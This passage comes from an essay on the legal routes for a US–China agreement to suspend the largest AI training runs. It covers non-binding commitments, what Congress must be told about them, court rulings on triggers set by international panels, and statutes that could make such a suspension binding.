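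A president could copy this design for AI only with powers the office already has. Obama only needed to stop applying sanctions, whereas a president who wanted to halt AI training would need a new power over companies. Export licences for AI chips would be easier to use. Under a political deal, the United States could license more chip exports to China once inspectors confirmed that China's largest training runs had stopped, and withdraw the licences if the runs resumed.

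### More political commitments, and what Congress learns of them

Bradley and colleagues built the first large databases of American non-binding agreements, covering more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal agreements, which look much like treaties but are not meant to bind. To find the formal ones, they searched agencies' websites, filed 23 requests for records and sued three departments. The number of formal agreements per year rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. Over a similar period, binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under President Clinton to 148 under President Obama, and treaties sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year to five.

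They warn that the data are incomplete. Old records are harder to find, so some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. The Defense Department alone had identified 6,000 documents that might be non-binding agreements and had released only several hundred. But nearly all the officials they interviewed said their agencies were relying more on such agreements.

This is probably partly substitution, but most of the formal agreements are about routine work. Of these agreements, 57 per cent involve cooperation between regulators and 53 per cent involve exchanging information, with many doing both. The data can't show how many would otherwise have been binding. One antitrust official said such agreements might later lead to binding ones, calling them "trust-building exercises" for newer partners such as China and India. He was describing how his own division works, and the databases do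 not track how often a binding agreement follows.

Until 2023, no general law required the government to tell Congress about non-binding instruments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 covered only binding agreements other than treaties, until Congress extended it in December 2022. Under the new rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of each "qualifying" non-binding instrument every month and explain the legal authority for it. It must also publish most of them. A text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. The senior opposition senator on the Senate committee can therefore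 force the department to report a text, as happened in April 2025 over arrangements to detain deported people in El Salvador.

The Act exempts texts made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If the State Department negotiated the 90-day promise as a political commitment, it would have to report it, but the Pentagon could make a promise about AI in weapons without reporting it. Spoken promises may also be exempt, because the Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no clear rule for non-binding ones. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen could go unreported for either reason, whereas the AI incident channel of September 2026 at least has a published text.

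Compliance has been uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that reports be more timely and complete. The publisher of the website Lawfare has sued the State Department over late and missing texts, and in August a judge let most of the case proceed.

Reporting also does not give Congress the power to block a political commitment. The State Department cited only the president's constitutional authority to represent the nation abroad as the basis for every non-binding text it had reported by July 2026, including one on the military use of AI. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee calls the Act "only the starting point" and says it does not replace consultation.

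### When the panel makes its finding

Even a ratified treaty might fail when triggered, because the duty to suspend training would depend on a later finding by an international panel, and American courts are reluctant to treat such later decisions as law.

A dispute about the pesticide methyl bromide shows the problem. The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing it by 2005 because it damages the ozone layer, except for uses the members later agreed were critical. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, up to 7,659 of it from new production. They had also decided that new production should be allowed only where existing stocks fell short. The US Environmental Protection Agency authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The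 Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

The group lost *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) in the D.C. Circuit. The court held that the members' decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce, so it did not need to decide whether the agency had followed them. The Protocol had left the details to later meetings, which made it an "agreement to agree". Treating the results as law would raise serious constitutional questions, since either Congress would have handed law-making to an international body or the members would have changed a treaty without the Senate's consent.

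The court gave the example of the United States ratifying a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

By the same reasoning, a treaty that told members to take whatever measures an AI panel thought necessary would give American courts nothing to enforce. The 90-day suspension has a stronger legal basis, because the treaty fixes the consequence in advance and the panel decides only a question of fact. American courts have long accepted laws that take effect when someone finds that a condition has been met. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a statute under which the president imposed tariffs on sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose own tariffs he found unfair. But the president made that finding, not a panel with foreign members. And unless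 the treaty defined "most AI research" precisely, a court might conclude that the panel was making policy.

Harry Edwards, one of the three judges in the methyl bromide case, stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not settle whether American courts must follow an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey. The Supreme Court largely answered that question two years later in *Medellín v. Texas*. The International Court of Justice had told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row because officials had not informed them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the United States had a duty under international law, but that neither the international ruling nor the president's order was binding on Texas without an Act of Congress. An AI panel's finding could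 similarly put the United States in breach of its promise to China without making it illegal for any laboratory to continue its work.

Congress can prevent this by writing the trigger into a statute. It had already done something similar for ozone in the Clean Air Act, which defines the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments", the votes by which members tighten their timetables. Both sides in the methyl bromide case agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether Congress may accept future changes in this way.

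An AI statute could start the suspension as soon as the panel published its finding, but companies would probably challenge that in court. Requiring an American official, such as the commerce secretary, to confirm the finding first would be safer, but the official could refuse. Congress could limit this risk by requiring confirmation within ten days unless the panel had broken its own rules.

Congress would also have to pass any law needed to carry out the agreement before the trigger occurs. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. With a similar delay, a suspension meant to begin within days would start a year and a half late.

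### What Congress and the administration might accept

Congress has so far focused mostly on domestic AI rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. The bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would give the government's AI testing center a basis in law. These proposals could help produce the measurements a trigger needs, but they do not include a plan for an agreement with China.

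In 1969 the Senate objected to one kind of triggered promise, in which presidents committed the country to use force abroad "upon the happening of certain events" without approval from Congress. Its resolution had no legal effect, but a report-and-wait law would. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes such laws as requiring the president to submit an agreement and delay it while Congress decides whether to act. Congress has used them for both binding and non-binding texts, including the Iran deal. A similar law for AI would give Congress a say before the president made the 90-day promise, though it would also give opponents another chance to stop it.

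The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, but not political commitments. In June 2026 it signed a non-binding memorandum with Iran, eight years after Trump withdrew from an earlier non-binding deal with the country. The administration's objections to global governance would apply most strongly to a treaty with a standing panel, and somewhat less to a direct understanding with China.

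Congress could make such an understanding legally binding inside the United States. In 2003 it passed a law to carry out the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of international trade. A similar law for AI could require American laboratories to suspend their largest training runs when the panel reported, for as long as China suspended its own. China would have no legal grounds to object if Congress later repealed the law, but a president could not repeal it alone.
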